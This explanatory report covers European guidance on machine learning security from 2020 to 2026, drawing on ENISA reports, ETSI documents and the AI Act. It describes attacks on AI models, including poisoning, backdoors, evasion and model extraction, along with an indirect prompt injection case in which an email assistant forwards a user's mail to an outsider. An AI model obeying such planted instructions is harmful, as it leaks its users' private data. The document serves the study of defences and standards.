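# How European agencies and standards bodies have worked to secure machine learning, from 2020 to 2026

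## Who writes European guidance on machine learning security, and what force does it have?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers give a learning algorithm examples, called training data, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers are good enough. Machine learning security is the work of protecting models, and the data and software around them, from people who want to make them fail, copy them or get at the data behind them. A good deal of this is ordinary computer security, since a model runs on a server that intruders can break into. The rest deals with weaknesses that come from learning from examples. Anyone who controls some of the training data has some control over the model, and a finished model can go wrong on inputs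 that its builders never thought to try.

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, have both published guidance on machine learning security since 2020. Neither makes law, although the EU's 2024 AI Act now includes a duty to resist some of the attacks they described. Their documents look similar but differ greatly in official standing.

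### The attacks

Security engineers classify harm by the property an attacker damages. In ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information, integrity means that information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete, and availability means that an authorised user can access and use a system on demand. If a hospital uses a model to read X-rays, confidentiality fails when patients' scans leak, integrity fails when someone makes the model miss tumours, and availability fails when the model is down and a doctor needs it.

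An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself, so that the model makes a mistake. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera system classify it as a speed limit sign, though no human driver would. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, if a spam filter learns from its users' reports, a spammer can open hundreds of accounts and mark junk messages as legitimate, which teaches the filter to let similar messages through. ETSI points out that careless collection can also corrupt the data.

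A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a face recognition lock might work correctly for every employee but also open for any stranger who wears one particular pair of glasses. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which makes the two easy to confuse. ETSI distinguishes them by when the attacker has to act. Poisoning requires action only during training, but a backdoor attacker must also supply the trigger when the model is in use. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

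Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a model or learning its parameters, the numbers set during training. Often the attacker only needs to be able to query the model. For example, if a lender sells credit scores online, a rival could submit thousands of invented applicants, record the scores and train its own model to reproduce them.

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a clinic trained the model only on its HIV patients, an attacker who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. A model's outputs are often more confident for records from its training data, and an attacker can measure that difference.

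Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text. An attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads this text in material it is processing for someone else. For example, an assistant summarising a user's inbox reads an email containing an instruction to forward the other emails to an outside address, and forwards them. ETSI's 2020 list of attack types had no entry for this. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes indirect prompt injection, alongside data poisoning, among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but does not include it in its list of defined terms.

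Some of the attacks affect more than one of the three security properties. Extraction and membership inference breach confidentiality. ETSI treats poisoning as a threat to integrity when developers collect and label data, and as a threat to availability when they train the model, reasoning that a model that gives wrong answers is no longer available for its job. An evasion attack can also damage availability if disguised malware gets past a detector and disables the system. The poisoned inbox in the last example breaches confidentiality by first compromising integrity.

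### The bodies

ENISA dates from 2004, and the EU strengthened its mandate with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It advises on policy, works with national governments and contributes to certification schemes for digital products. In 2020, after the European Commission stressed in a White Paper that AI needed to be secure, ENISA launched an ad hoc working group on AI with 15 members and seven observers. The group was to advise the agency and help it describe the threats to AI systems and write guidelines proportionate to the risk.

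ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), the group's first large product, lists members from public authorities (Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the Italian data protection authority), companies such as Airbus, AXA, Mastercard and Orange Polska, universities in Milan, Piraeus and Porto, a trade association and a think tank. ETSI was an observer, as were two Commission departments, Europol, the European Defence Agency and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and justice databases. A later ENISA news item, *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2021), counts these observers as members, but the 2020 report lists them separately. ENISA thanked both members and observers without recording who contributed what. ENISA and ETSI were therefore certainly in contact when each was writing its first account of the problem,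 but how far either shaped the other's text is an open question.

ETSI is a not-for-profit association based at Sophia Antipolis in the south of France, best known for its part in the GSM mobile phone standard. Companies, public bodies and research institutes join it directly, and in 2019 it had more than 850 members from 65 countries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) recognises it as one of three European standardisation organisations. The other two are CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering). Both are organised by national representation, so a firm that wants a say in their work normally goes through its own country's standards body. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee's remit is primarily to underpin EU legislation, policies,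 principles and values.

The Commission also has a scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, which was an observer in ENISA's group. The Centre's AI Watch project produced an early working definition of artificial intelligence, and the Centre has since advised on what standards for the AI Act should look like.

ETSI has handled AI security through one group, which has had two names. ETSI (2019) announced the Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence on 1 October 2019 and scheduled its first meeting for 23 October. The founders included the telecoms companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre. Their three aims were to secure AI from attack, to defend against attackers who use AI, and to use AI to improve security. Most European guidance on machine learning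 concerns the first aim. The founders complained that people had no common understanding of what counted as an attack on AI, and much of the group's early work was on defining terms.

An Industry Specification Group is quick to set up, but under ETSI's rules it cannot take on work that the Commission has formally requested. ETSI (2023) gave this as the reason for turning the group into a Technical Committee, a change it announced on 17 October 2023 with the coming AI Act in view. At its first meeting, on 4 December, the committee elected Scott Cadzow as chair and took over the old group's programme of work (ETSI, 2023). The new status made the group eligible for Commission requests, but Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, told a workshop in May 2025 that the Commission had not invited ETSI to answer its request for standards under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC lead the drafting of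 those standards, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

### From report to harmonised standard

The current text of the EU's standardisation regulation defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory" (European Union, 2024). A standard's force comes instead from a law that attaches consequences to it, a contract that refers to it, or a customer who asks for it.

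ETSI documents use strict language, which makes it easy to forget that compliance is voluntary. Under the drafting rules of ETSI (2026), "shall" marks a requirement that a developer has to meet exactly to claim compliance with the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the drafters prefer but a developer can skip and still claim compliance. A developer who has never claimed to comply can ignore both. ETSI's drafters may not use "must", except in direct citation.

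An ENISA report has the least formal force of these documents. According to its legal notice, the 2020 report gives the agency's views, is for information only and has no legal effect unless ENISA adopts it under the Cybersecurity Act. No outside body votes on it. A regulator or buyer may give it weight because it comes from an expert EU agency, but it contains no rule that either could enforce.

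An ETSI Group Report needs formal approval but has little force. The specification group that writes it also approves it, and the 2020 problem statement carries a disclaimer that it represents the views of the members who took part, not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. A Technical Report is the equivalent document from a Technical Committee, and ETSI's *Understanding standards* describes its purpose as explanation. ETSI's drafting guidance bars both kinds of report from using "shall" or any other wording that implies a requirement. According to Cadzow's list of publications, the problem statement was republished as a Technical Report in January 2025, which gave it a committee's approval but added no requirements.

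An ETSI Technical Specification contains requirements. The committee that drafts it can approve it alone, so ETSI uses this type of document when requirements are needed quickly. CEN also publishes Technical Specifications, but reserves them for fields where the state of the art is not yet stable enough for a European Standard, which describes machine learning security fairly well.

A European Standard needs approval from the national standards organisations as well as the committee. ETSI's *Standards making process* sets out the ordinary route. At least four members propose the work. Once the committee has approved a draft, the national organisations consult interested parties in their own countries and then vote. Each country's vote has a fixed weight, and the draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour. If the consultation brings in technical comments, the committee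 has to work through them, and even minor changes to the text lead to another vote.

The national organisations then adopt the standard as a national standard by printing the identical text, issuing an endorsement sheet or announcing it in an official journal. They must also withdraw any conflicting national standard by an agreed date. While the European text is being prepared, they undertake not to start national work that would prejudice it. A company that sells in many of these countries can therefore work from one text. None of this applies to an ETSI Technical Specification.

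ETSI has issued its AI security requirements as both a Technical Specification and a European Standard. They began as a British government code of practice, according to the AI Standards Hub. ETSI completed the specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and had a draft of the standard ready by September. National standards bodies approved the draft, and it was adopted as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard nationally and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists it as valid from 31 December 2025, well before the deadline.

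The same Estonian entry lists "None" for the directives or regulations that EN 304 223 supports. This distinguishes it from a harmonised standard, the strongest kind, which is a European Standard that the Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Only the standardisation bodies of EU member states take part in the final vote on a harmonised standard, whereas countries outside the Union can also vote on an ordinary European Standard. After publication, ETSI counts the standard as harmonised only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

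Once a standard is cited, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. The AI Act sets out this rule in *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It applies to general-purpose AI models and to high-risk AI systems, which are those in the Act's listed categories that face its strictest product duties. The presumption is limited to what the standard covers, so a company following a standard that deals with poisoning but not evasion must still show by other means that it has dealt with evasion. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must persuade an authority that its own way of complying is good enough, which most companies would rather avoid.

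A developer can therefore meet every mandatory requirement in EN 304 223 and gain no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standards that would provide that presumption have been slow to arrive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives this delay as one reason for easing the Act's timetable. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

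### The documents in order

ENISA did most of its publishing early. It released a report on controls a year after its threat report. ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), published that March, addressed standards, and the agency also published a framework of good practice that year. ETSI published more after the group became a committee. Cadzow counted 16 publications in the committee's first 18 months, some of them carried over from the old group. Those on defences and testing are the most relevant here. The table includes the two EU laws for context.

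| Date | Document | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | ENISA, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* | Agency report | Threats to AI systems |
| December 2020 | ETSI, GR SAI 004, *Problem Statement* | Group Report | What securing AI involves |
| December 2021 | ENISA, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* | Agency report | Vulnerabilities and controls |
| March 2023 | ENISA, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* | Agency report | Existing and missing standards |
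| 2023 | ENISA, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* | Agency report | Good practice |
| June 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | EU law | Duties for AI systems and models |
| July 2024 | ETSI, TR 104 222, *Mitigation Strategy Report* | Technical Report | Technical defences |
| July 2024 | ETSI, TR 104 066, *Security Testing of AI* | Technical Report | Testing |
| April 2025 | ETSI, TS 104 223 | Technical Specification | Baseline security requirements |
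| December 2025 | ETSI, EN 304 223 | European Standard | Baseline security requirements |
| July 2026 | European Union, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | EU law | Later dates for high-risk duties |

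## How did ENISA map the threats to AI systems in 2020?

ENISA's threat report of December 2020 lists the parts of an AI system, the people who might harm them and the ways each part could fail. ENISA wanted to give policymakers, engineers and standards bodies a common account of the problem before they wrote rules or chose defences. When it released the report, ENISA called it a baseline that technical experts could use in risk assessments for particular systems.

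ENISA distinguished three relations between AI and cybersecurity: protecting AI, using AI for defence (as in antivirus software that learns to recognise new malware), and malicious use of AI, for example to crack passwords or run fake social media accounts. These are close to the three aims that the ETSI group had set itself a year earlier. The report deals mainly with protecting AI, because ENISA reasoned that nobody can rely on AI for defence until the AI is secure. The groups overlap, because ENISA also put attacks that subvert existing AI systems under malicious use. A spammer's attempt to poison a spam filter therefore falls under both malicious use and protecting AI.

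### Stages, assets and attackers

ENISA described the life of a machine learning system in twelve stages to find everything that might need protection. Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. It defines the business goal, collects records of past payments (data ingestion) and looks through them for gaps and odd patterns (data exploration). In pre-processing, it cleans the records and labels each payment as fraudulent or honest. In feature selection, it keeps only the details that help tell the two apart, such as the amount and the country. The bank then chooses a type of model, trains it, and tunes the settings that training cannot learn from the data. If it has few examples of fraud, it may use transfer learning, starting from a model that another company has already trained. The bank then deploys the model, and during maintenance staff check whether accuracy falls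 as fraudsters change their habits. In the last stage, business understanding, the bank works out whether the model was worth the money.

ENISA acknowledged that these stages overlap in real projects, since developers usually tune a model while training it. It designed the stages around machine learning, which accounted for most AI in use, and left other fields, such as robotics, for later work.

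ENISA then listed about 70 assets, or things of value that need protection, and assigned each to one or more stages. The assets fall into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. The environment and tools category covers cloud services, software libraries and processors. Artefacts are a mixed group that includes access permissions, test cases and the business model. Actors are people and companies, such as data scientists, cloud providers and end users, so an engineer is an asset to protect as well as a possible source of harm.

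ENISA named seven kinds of threat actor. Cybercriminals want money and might hold a warehouse's AI system to ransom. Insiders, who include careless employees, might steal a dataset or corrupt it by accident. States look for weaknesses in other countries' systems, and terrorists might turn driverless cars into weapons. Hacktivists, who attack for a cause, might break into an AI system for publicity. Unskilled attackers run programs that other people wrote. Competitors might attack a rival to gain market share.

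### From three security properties to thirteen

ENISA's threat modelling method has five steps. An analyst decides which security properties the system should have, maps the system and picks out the critical assets. The analyst then identifies threats that would deprive those assets of the chosen properties and checks whether the system is vulnerable to them. In the 2020 report, ENISA largely stopped after the fourth step.

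ENISA started its list of properties with the classic triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It added three more from traditional security: authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation (people cannot later deny what they did). It took another seven from the trustworthy AI checklist of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. For each threat, ENISA recorded only the effect on the triad and gave rules for working out the effect on the other ten properties.

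| Property | Parts of the triad it depends on |
|---|---|
| Authenticity, non-repudiation, accountability | Integrity |
| Authorisation | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Robustness, safety | Integrity, availability |
| Trustworthiness, transparency, explainability, personal data protection | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |

Robustness, for example, may suffer when a threat damages integrity or availability. (ENISA wrote "and" for robustness and "or" for safety, without explaining whether it meant a difference.)

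The rules save a lot of work. A bank's security team probably already rates its systems on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it can add an AI system without learning a new method. The rules also connect technical faults to policymakers' concerns. ENISA gives the example of an automated decision system with biased input data, which it treats as a failure of integrity. The system classifies people wrongly and shuts them out of services, which is a data protection problem.

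But readers can learn little from the rules about the properties that matter most for AI. Four of the seven properties from the checklist depend on the whole triad, so every threat in the report may affect them. Under these rules, even a flood in a data centre may harm explainability, so the rules don't help an engineer who is trying to make a model easier to explain.

The rules also cover only cases where damage causes a model to lose these properties, but a model can lack them without being damaged. A large neural network is hard to explain from the start, and a camera system that fails in fog is not robust even if nobody has attacked it.

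Calling evasion a threat to integrity also uses the word more broadly than usual. When someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the model's files are unchanged and the camera's picture of the sign is accurate, but the model's answer is wrong. An engineer who sees "integrity" beside this threat might add checks for altered files, none of which would detect the attack.

### The 74 threats

ENISA sorted the threats into eight categories from its existing taxonomy for information technology in general. It counted 74 threats, but Annex B, which describes them, has 96 entries because some threats appear in more than one category.

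| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | 39 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors |
| Unintentional damage | 19 | Unrepresentative data, misconfiguration |
| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | Missing documentation, failure of an outside supplier |
| Legal | 9 | Breach of a service contract, dependence on one vendor |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | 5 | Data theft, weak encryption |
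| Physical attacks | 5 | Sabotage of hardware |
| Outages | 2 | Loss of a communication network |
| Disasters | 2 | Earthquake, flood |

ENISA listed most of the attacks that exploit learning from examples under nefarious activity, but they are not easy to find there. Evasion, for example, is split across four entries. One covers adversarial examples in general, which ENISA described as among the "most prominent and highly publicized threats", and another covers the misclassification they cause. A third covers transferability, which means that an input that fools one model tends to fool others too. The last, "White-box, targeted or non-targeted", describes how much the attacker knows and what wrong answer the attacker wants, so it is hardly a separate threat.

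ENISA listed backdoors under two main entries, one for triggers that an attacker plants through the training data and one for models that come from a supplier with a backdoor already inside. To illustrate the first, ENISA described an attacker who adds a picture containing a pixel pattern to a surveillance system's training data and labels it "policeman". Later the attacker walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, and no alarm goes off.

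Membership inference and model extraction are harder to find in the annex because ENISA used neither name. It listed both under "Elevation-of-Privilege", a traditional security term for gaining more access than the system's owner intended.

Listing accidents beside attacks has a practical benefit. If an employee mislabels a thousand payments by mistake, the resulting model may be as bad as one that a fraudster sabotaged, and the same check on the labels could catch both. ENISA therefore listed bad labelling under abuse, unintentional damage and failures. It marked bad labelling as a threat to availability and integrity under abuse, to availability alone under unintentional damage, and to confidentiality and integrity under failures, but gave no reason for the differences. Because accountability depends on integrity in ENISA's rules, accidental mislabelling threatens accountability when it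 is classed as a failure but not when it is classed as unintentional damage.

Some entries in ENISA's list have little to do with attacks or even with AI. ENISA conceded that dependence on a single vendor might not be a cybersecurity threat. It included environmental phenomena because climate change was, according to its incident reports, the main cause of telecom outages. ENISA's 2023 framework of good practice separated technical threats, such as poisoning, from social threats, such as bias.

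### Tracing a poisoning attack

Suppose an employee of the bank is working with a fraud ring and relabels 2,000 fraudulent payments as legitimate. When the bank trains its model on these records, the model learns to let similar payments through.

In ENISA's scheme, the asset is training data, which belongs to the data category. ENISA assigned it to the model selection, model training and transfer learning stages of the lifecycle. The threat is data poisoning, and ENISA's entry covers both intruders and attackers with legitimate access, like this employee. Poisoning affects integrity and availability, and under ENISA's rules it may also affect nearly all the other properties, including robustness and safety.

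The scheme helps least with deciding when to act. The employee changed the labels during pre-processing, before any of the stages that ENISA assigned to training data, and the bank would probably notice the damage only after deployment. ENISA assigned a separate asset, the labelled dataset, to pre-processing, but the bank has to know to look for it. The poisoning entry is also odd because ENISA listed processes, tools and models as the affected assets and left out data.

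ENISA also assumed, in a footnote to the lifecycle chapter, that data sources were already secure. This is a large assumption in a report that covers poisoning, especially since Annex B has an entry for data suppliers who have been compromised or who manipulate the data they send.

### What ENISA left for later

ENISA did not rank threats or attackers by likelihood. It argued that AI systems vary so much that likelihood and impact have to be assessed sector by sector. This is reasonable, because stickers are a serious threat to a car's camera but hardly matter to a model that forecasts electricity demand. However, the list includes both poisoning and earthquakes without showing which deserves attention first, so a small company that can afford only a few protective measures gets no help choosing them.

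ENISA gave a similar reason for mostly leaving out vulnerabilities, though the report's objectives included them. It argued that whether a system is vulnerable depends on how people use it. This is less convincing, because some weaknesses are common to many systems. Small changes to an image can fool models built for different jobs, and ENISA's own entry on transferability shows that it knew weaknesses could carry over from one model to another. It could have described such shared weaknesses without studying each sector.

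The report also has no list of controls. ENISA wanted a "toolbox" of protective measures to follow from risk assessments, and said that robust systems needed more research. It promised controls in its press release and published a list a year later in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, that study followed from the threat report's finding that algorithms need to withstand manipulated data.

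ENISA and its working group drew the assets and threats in the inventory from specifications, white papers and research literature, and did not evaluate the assumptions in those sources. Annex B may therefore include threats that someone had described but no one had experienced.

### The driving study

Self-driving cars were the first sector to be studied more closely. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, covers cars that can drive themselves either in certain conditions or everywhere. Three of the authors were from ENISA and three from the Joint Research Centre. ENISA published the study on 11 February 2021, two months after the threat report.

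The report described five hypothetical attacks. For each, it listed the attacker's steps and possible countermeasures, and rated the impact, the difficulty of detection, the risk of the attack spreading, and the effort of recovery.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Impact | Risk of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and markings | Uses stickers, paint or projected light to make cars misread the road | Medium to high | Low |
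| Tampering inside the car | Breaks in through the dashboard computer and alters the data that the planning software receives | High | High |
| Poisoned stop signs | Gets a harmful lesson into the manufacturer's next model update | High | Medium |
| Rogue update | Breaks into the manufacturer's servers and sends a corrupted model to the fleet | High to crucial | High |
| Jamming and false signals | Blocks sensors or sends false satellite positions | High to crucial | High |

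In the poisoning scenario, an attacker puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". Passing cars stop to be safe and report the unusual sign to the manufacturer. A human operator sees that it is not a real stop sign and teaches the model not to stop for it. The attacker repeats this with several cars to make sure the correction gets into the next update, then uses stickers to turn the T on real stop signs into an H. Dede and colleagues thought that careful review of the reported cases could easily catch this. But the operator's correction is accurate, so a reviewer would have to suspect the sign rather than the operator's label.

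Three scenarios have a high risk of spreading, and none of them depends on altering the road. For the rogue update, in which the attacker could stop a whole fleet from detecting pedestrians, the study lists sixteen countermeasures. All are ordinary security measures, such as intrusion detection, audit logs and checking that software is authentic before installing it. Stickers, by contrast, affect only the cars that pass them. The first countermeasure listed for stickers is "hardening against adversarial examples", but according to another part of the study, training a model on such examples protects it only against a limited set of attacks. The other suggestions are more practical, such as comparing what the camera sees with a stored map.

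In a short experiment, they also used the YOLOv5 software to train a system to detect traffic signs in German road scenes, and then attacked it in two ways. In the first attack, they made tiny changes across a whole image that contained two signs, and the system detected more than 100. This damages availability, because the car might respond too slowly or ignore the real signs. In the second, they changed a small patch on a "keep right" sign, as a sticker would, and the system classified it as "priority road". This damages integrity. Both attacks use adversarial examples, so ENISA had good reason to list both properties beside that threat. However, the researchers edited digital images instead of putting a sticker on a real sign, and they showed one example of each attack without a success rate. The experiment shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work on the road.

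Other researchers had already fooled real cars. Dede and colleagues described a team who used black tape to lengthen the middle line of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, so that a Tesla read it as 85 mph. Another team used a projector on a drone to show a false sign to Mobileye, a commercial driver assistance system. Dede and colleagues wrote that knowledge of the problem was still limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. They rated the impact of each scenario but not its likelihood, so even this study of a single sector did not provide the ranking that ENISA had left to sector studies.

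Their recommendations fall into five groups:

- **Validation:** Manufacturers should test the security of models and data throughout the life of the car, because each update can introduce new weaknesses. They should also keep records that let investigators reconstruct a car's decisions after an accident.
- **Supply chain:** Everyone who supplies parts or software should follow a common AI security policy. A car can contain dozens of electronic control units from several manufacturers, and developers often use ready-made models of uncertain origin.
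- **Integration:** Companies should combine AI security with ordinary security and design for both from the start.
- **Incidents:** Response plans should cover AI failures, and senior managers should take part in drills.
- **Expertise:** Car engineers, machine learning specialists and security specialists should work in the same teams.

Most of this advice is about how to run a company, and much of it would suit any maker of complicated software. One recommendation may do harm. Dede and colleagues encouraged the industry to use "homogeneous AI solutions", partly so that different companies' systems could work together, but they had also explained that adversarial examples often transfer between similar models. If most manufacturers used similar models to read road signs, a sticker that fooled one car would be more likely to fool the others.

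The report acknowledged that it could offer little to developers who wanted a ready-made design. In ordinary software, a programmer can prevent SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, by using a standard technique called prepared statements. According to the report, AI components lacked equivalent patterns.

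## How did ETSI define the problem of securing AI?

ETSI's specification group published its Problem Statement in December 2020, the same month as ENISA's threat report. ETSI defined the problem as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems throughout their life cycle. It covered only difficulties specific to machine learning and left out those that affect all hardware and software, such as floods and broken service contracts.

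ETSI defined AI as a system's ability to handle representations and procedures to perform tasks that people would consider intelligent if a human performed them. This definition is so broad that it might include a pocket calculator, since most people think long division takes intelligence. ETSI acknowledged that the field is broad and limited the report to machine learning.

ETSI also defined security more narrowly than ENISA did. It used the three classic properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while ENISA used thirteen, and it discussed bias, ethics and explainability in a separate chapter. It argued that bias is not necessarily a security issue and that explainability has more to do with assurance and trust.

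### The processing chain

ETSI divided the life of a machine learning system into eight stages. Unlike ENISA, it left out business planning and made testing a separate stage. For each stage, it recorded which of the three properties are at risk.

| Stage | What developers do | Properties at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Collect data from cameras, phones, log files and other sources | Integrity |
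| Data curation | Clean, combine and label the data | Integrity |
| Model design | Choose the model's structure and equations | None specific to machine learning |
| Software build | Write the program | None specific to machine learning |
| Training | Adjust the model's parameters | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Testing | Try the model on data they had set aside | Availability |
| Deployment | Put the model to work | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
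| Upgrades | Change the model or its software | Integrity, availability |

ETSI listed no confidentiality problems for the first two stages, although a hospital's scans could leak while staff collect or label them. This follows from its decision to leave out problems common to all kinds of systems, such as data theft. ETSI also listed no problems for the software build stage, which is harder to justify. Its section on training describes an attacker who modifies the learning algorithm so that the model gets certain inputs wrong but still passes the customer's tests, and the attacker would have to make that change in the software.

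The entry for testing is also odd, because the same weakness can fall under availability or integrity depending on whether a tester or an attacker finds it. For testing, ETSI reasoned that a model that fails on adversarial examples does not provide the service in its specification, so the failure damages availability. At the deployment stage, ETSI treated attacks with altered inputs mainly as a threat to integrity.

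ETSI considered training the most critical stage because it establishes how the model will behave. One threat it described at this stage is an attacker hiding training data in the model to extract later. For example, a hospital might train a model on patients' records using software from a dishonest supplier. The software adds invented records to the training data, with labels that together encode real patients' details. The model memorises these labels, so the supplier can later submit the invented records to the finished model and decode the details from its answers. An attacker who knows something about the model's parameters can instead hide the information in bits that the parameters don't use.

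Another threat, "denial of features", affects programs that sort unlabelled data into groups. These programs may weight each feature by how useful it is. If a shop groups its customers mainly by what they buy, an attacker who reverses the weights can make the program group them by something irrelevant instead.

ETSI classed attackers by what they know. All of them know the system's inputs and outputs. Those with full knowledge also know its design and internal operation, those with partial knowledge understand these to a limited extent, and those with zero knowledge do not know them at all. (Cryptographers use "zero knowledge" for something different, a way to prove that you know a secret without revealing it.)

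The section on deployment covers membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker works back from a model's answer to the input that produced it. But ETSI named backdoors as the main threat to the confidentiality of training data. That choice is puzzling, because ETSI defined a backdoor as a planted pattern that produces an unexpected output, though it makes sense for attacks like the one on the hospital, where the invented records work as triggers.

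### Four types of attack

ETSI grouped attacks into poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering.

ETSI described three ways to poison a model. An attacker can put wrong or wrongly labelled examples into the training data, which is hard to detect because datasets are large and often come from many sources. An attacker can also interfere with the learning process. In federated learning, for example, each phone might train a small model on its owner's typing and send only that model to a company, which combines thousands of them. This keeps the typing private, but someone who controls a few phones can send distorted models. Finally, an attacker can replace the finished model with another, which ETSI acknowledged is much like a traditional cyberattack.

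ETSI pointed out that an attacker does not have to compromise the system in an evasion attack, because the system "simply behaves as it should". ETSI still listed evasion under integrity, as ENISA did.

A backdoor can get into a model without any poisoned data, because a model built on top of an existing one can inherit its backdoor. ETSI distinguished backdoors from poisoning by when the attacker acts, but its third kind of poisoning does not fit this distinction, because an attacker who replaces a deployed model acts after training.

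Reverse engineering means working out how a closed system operates. ETSI cited a 2016 study that used model extraction to reproduce the function of machine learning systems, and a 2018 study that inferred facts about closed models from a series of queries. It described membership inference and model inversion as closely related to reverse engineering but did not cover them in its section on the topic.

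### The cases

Few of the cases in ETSI's chapter were attacks that people had observed in the real world, although ETSI introduced the chapter as a description of such attacks.

The ad-blocker case comes closest, although the attackers were researchers rather than advertisers. Most ad blockers look for signs of advertising in a page's code or web addresses, which advertisers can disguise. A perceptual ad blocker instead looks at the page's visible content, as a person would. In 2019, Tramèr and colleagues described nine general classes of attack on such blockers and made adversarial examples for eight ad classifiers then on the market.

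ETSI's malware case centres on a defence, a detector for mobile apps by Millar and colleagues. ETSI explained that malware authors disguise their programs to get past detectors, some of which use machine learning. The mobile app detector withstood four disguise techniques in tests on almost 70,000 harmful and harmless samples. ETSI did not name an incident in which disguised malware had fooled a machine learning detector.

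The other four cases are deepfakes, imitated handwriting, synthetic speech and a chatbot that copied the speaking style of television characters. In these, AI is mainly a tool that someone could misuse, for example to forge a signature or get past a voice recognition lock.

ETSI described a better example in its discussion of bias, but did not list it as an attack. In 2016 a company launched a chatbot that talked to people on social networks, and within hours internet trolls had manipulated it into posting highly offensive messages. If the chatbot was learning from its conversations, the trolls were poisoning its data.

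The Problem Statement acknowledged that many theoretical attacks were only of academic interest, because attackers lacked a motive or a reward. It is therefore good evidence that attacks on machine learning were possible in 2020, but not that criminals were carrying them out.

### Data suppliers and hardware

ENISA's threat report had assumed that data sources were secure. ETSI dealt with those sources in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021). According to the report's abstract, developers often can't get enough suitable data and turn to less suitable sources. This gives attackers more places to interfere.

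The report covers tampering but not theft. ETSI distinguished between adding malicious examples to a dataset, altering existing examples and altering their labels. Models can also be part of the supply chain, because developers sometimes use one model's output to train another. A poisoned model can then produce poisoned data. Defenders can sometimes detect poisoned data by analysing the model, or a poisoned model by analysing the data.

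ETSI looked for laws, policies and standards that specifically covered the security of data supply chains and found none, which was the report's main finding. It thought that ordinary security practice could deal with many of the threats, but that standards written for AI data would still be valuable. In the meantime, it offered general principles for people who design these supply chains. The report was reissued as TR 104 048 in January 2025, according to a list in Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* (2025).

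In the Problem Statement, ETSI also said that specialised chips brought an entirely different set of weaknesses, which it did not have room to analyse. It did mention that developers can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, but that the model may run more slowly there than on the graphics processors they normally use.

ETSI returned to the subject in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a 31-page report on both general-purpose and specialised hardware. It covers ways to use hardware against the attacks in ETSI's survey of defences. ETSI (2022) said when announcing the report that AI hardware has security requirements beyond the general ones, partly because attackers can use AI against computing, storage and communication equipment. The report could not impose requirements because it was a Group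 Report. ETSI published requirements four years later in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026).

### From a list to an ontology

The ETSI group's founders wanted a common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI, and the group tried to provide one in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022). In information science, an ontology describes the concepts in a field and the relations between them.

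A taxonomy has only one kind of relation, "is a". In ETSI's older taxonomy of threats, forgery is a manipulation, and manipulation is a threat. An ontology can also include statements such as "a threat agent enacts a threat" or "a countermeasure protects an asset". Each statement has a subject, a predicate and an object.

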